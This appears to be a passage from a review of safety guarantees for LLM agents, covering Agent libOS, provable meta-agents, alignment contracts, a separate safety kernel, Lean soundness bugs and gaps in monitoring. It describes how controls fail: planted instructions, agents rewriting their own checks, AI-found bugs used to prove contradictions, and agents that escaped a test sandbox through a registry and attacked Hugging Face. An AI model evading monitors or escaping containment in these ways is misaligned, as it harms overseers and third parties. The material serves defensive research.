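Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks that included loading Skills, running self-written tools, starting child agents and reusing checkpoints. The scripts replaced the language model, so these tests measure the host's checks and not a model's judgement. Zhang also removed individual protections and tried three deliberately simple alternatives:

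| Set-up | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the primitive | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate memory areas for agents | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without narrowing of permissions for forked agents | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Simple wrapper around each tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
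| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Fixed rules for each category of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

The full system also never refused an action it should have allowed. Removing the approval step caused no unauthorised effects, so these tasks give no evidence that the step improves safety. The evidence for the other two protections comes from only three effects.

A real language model then completed 12 runs across four kinds of job, all safely and successfully. In one job, it handled a refund through a web browser and had to ignore an instruction planted in the customer's data. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, and Zhang does not present the results as general rates.

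Agent libOS has tests for its invariants but no formal proof that the code maintains them. It runs as an ordinary Python program, so if the host lets an agent run a program directly on the computer, that program has the same access as the host's user account and can bypass the built-in operations. Zhang recommends containers or virtual machines where this matters. An agent can also do harm within its permissions, for example by deleting the wrong paragraph in `docs`.

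### Agents that can only propose changes

Sterling proves a similar separation mathematically, for a simplified model of a system called Agentic Redux. In Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, each agent receives only a *slice* of the system's state and can propose a change to it. A fixed program called the *meta-agent*, which is not a language model, has access to the whole state and handles one proposal at a time:

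1. It calculates the state *ŝ* that the proposal would produce.
2. It checks the invariants on *ŝ*.
3. If they all hold, *ŝ* becomes the new state. Otherwise the state stays as it was, and the meta-agent either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.
4. It adds one permanent entry to a log.

Sterling designed this to determine which drug tests a public health programme in Arizona will pay for. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test may have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit is one every 7 days. Suppose such a patient has a detailed test on 23 March, then a quick test detects opioids on 26 March and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent with the patient's old status would treat the new test as covered. The meta-agent has the updated status and rejects the claim, because this would be the second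 detailed test within 7 days.

The main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach. The proof by induction works because only step 3 changes the state, and only to one that has passed the checks. The theorem covers any sequence of outside responses *ω*, including every possible answer from a language model.

*Agent confinement* has two parts. One limits what an agent can observe. If two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ give the agent the same slice, it makes the same proposal in both, provided that the outside responses are also the same:

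slice(*s*₁) = slice(*s*₂) ⇒ agent(slice(*s*₁), *ω*) = agent(slice(*s*₂), *ω*).

The other part limits what it can change: asking an agent for a proposal leaves the state exactly as it was.

Sterling's *type safety* theorem covers the small programming language used to write the model. A well-typed program stays well typed as it runs. Until it finishes, it can always take another step unless it is waiting for a function that gives no result, such as an agent that never answers. The types prevent a program from submitting the word "approved" where the meta-agent expects a proposal. They do not check whether a proposal suits the agent's role, so they would accept a clinical action from a billing agent. Sterling leaves that check to the definition of an agent. None of the other theorems depends on type safety.

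Confinement also follows directly from a definition, because Sterling defines an agent as a function that receives only its slice of the state. A real billing agent with a database tool might be able to look up the whole patient record, and the theorem would not apply to it. The invariants cover only recorded data, so the meta-agent approves the claim if nobody has entered the positive result of 26 March. When the meta-agent refers a case to a person, that person's decision can break an invariant, so the guarantee then covers only systems in which every such decision preserves the invariants.

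A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions. Sterling does not report checking the proofs by computer, though the main induction is short enough to follow by hand. Because real software has bugs, Sterling recommends a separate layer that monitors each agent for the behaviour the types should prevent.

### Contracts for agents that test websites

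In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) used Lean to check their core theorems by computer. Their agents look for security flaws in a client's website, so the same action can be legitimate on one site and an attack on another. A contract sets which targets are in scope, which actions the agent may and may not take, what total resources it may use, and who may receive the findings.

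In one example, the agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, which read a page or its headers. It may send at most 10,000 of them, only to the client's own subdomains, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. If a page redirects the agent to a similar address that belongs to someone else, the monitor blocks the next request, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the page.

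Let *P* be any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, and let Run(*P*) be the actions that the monitor allows under contract *C*. The main theorem is

Run(*P*) ⊨ *C* for every *P*,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The monitor adds an action to the sequence only if the contract permits it after everything that came before.

A system of agents may also change its own structure, for example by starting a sub-agent or switching to another model. Write *G* for the current arrangement of parts and *f* for a change to it. The change is *contract-preserving* if

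Safe(*G*) ⇒ Safe(*f*(*G*)).

The Lean proof shows that if the system starts in a safe arrangement and every change is contract-preserving, it is still in a safe arrangement after any finite number of changes. Another theorem concludes that everything the final arrangement does satisfies the contract, but it assumes this of every safe arrangement. David and colleagues describe this part as "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee".

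They also prove a more concrete version, in which a system is safe if a flag shows that the monitor checks all of the system's actions. If a change adds a sub-agent with its own unmonitored internet connection, a correct model of the change would switch the flag off, so the change would not be contract-preserving. A real network has no such flag, so an engineer has to notice the connection.

The theorems leave three tasks to whoever installs the system:

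- Every real action must produce an accurate description for the monitor.
- The description must arrive before the action happens, and a refusal must stop the action.
- The description must list every disclosure that the contract is meant to control.

A rule that allows only GET and HEAD web requests needs a monitor that reads requests before they are encrypted, because encryption hides a request's type from a monitor in the operating system's kernel. Even with such a monitor, an agent could hide confidential data inside a request that the contract allows, because the model does not include the contents of requests.

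David and colleagues also prove that any sequence of actions that satisfies a stricter contract satisfies the original one. A designer could use this to give sub-agents narrower contracts, but the theorem covers only a single sequence. Two sub-agents that each send 10,000 requests might both satisfy their contracts while together they send 20,000. The monitor would have to count their requests together, as Agent libOS does when it counts a child's use against its ancestors.

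### A separate process in a memory-safe language

All of these results assume that the agent cannot alter the program that checks it. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a kernel that their company, ARYA Labs, built to prevent such changes. An agent that can rewrite its own Python program could also replace a check inside that program, so the kernel runs as a separate process.

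The kernel is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most of the memory errors that attackers use to take over programs. Programmers can turn off some of these protections in sections marked `unsafe`, but the kernel's build settings reject these sections in its own code. The types of request the kernel accepts are fixed at compile time, so an agent cannot add one by sending a message. Some policies, such as which software modules an agent may load, can still change while the system runs. A separate Python process handles those changes, with restrictions on who can make them and how large they can be.

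The agent will not start if it cannot reach the kernel, and it stops taking important actions if it loses contact for too long. Disabling the kernel therefore also disables the agent. Dobrin and Chmiel say the agent cannot choose whether to use the control, but this is true only if the installation leaves no other path to important actions. They also assume that the host computer, the network and the operator's keys are secure.

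The proof about the shipped code covers one small function. This function decides when a *circuit breaker* refuses requests, which it does for a while after the kernel has repeatedly failed to respond, before trying again. The verification tool Kani checked the function for all 12 combinations of its inputs. The function does not decide which actions the policy allows, so the proof would still hold if the policy contained a mistake. A second proof covers more of the design, but it applies to a model of the software, not the code.

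### Errors in the proof checker

According to *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a proof of safety covers a running system only if four conditions hold, none of which the proof itself establishes. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be free of contradictions, the formal definition of safety must match what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system.

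The first condition failed several times in Lean in 2026. Lean's *kernel* checks each step of a proof, and a bug that lets it accept a false statement is called a *soundness bug*. Even one is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that could prove a contradiction could also "prove" that any change to itself was contract-preserving.

A release note from Lean (2026) for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people or programs that may be dishonest.

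Another soundness bug, fixed six days later in version 4.32.2, did affect comparator. Ramana Kumar exposed it with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say the fix came one hour after the formal report. According to Lean's release note, nanoda, a separate proof checker, did not have the same bug. However, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

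Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs, which OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the checker. An OpenAI agent had used one of the bugs to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

These bugs give little reason to doubt the theorems of David and colleagues, because the proofs are short and can be followed on paper. The risk is greater when an adaptive component writes the proofs, as in the self-modifying Lean agents. A program that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof. A second checker makes this harder, and the Lean project says that an external checker such as nanoda catches some of the bugs that affect comparator, but Kumar's example shows that two checkers can still fail together.

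### Paths around the monitor

Kang and Kim's fourth condition, that the model must match the deployed system, includes complete mediation, which means that every path out of the system goes through the monitor. Engineers can check this if they can list every path, but the list must also match the system as installed.

Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through a software registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but its monitoring did not cover that path. Also in 2026, outside testers found gaps in an AI developer's monitoring of its internal agents, and the developer then widened its coverage.
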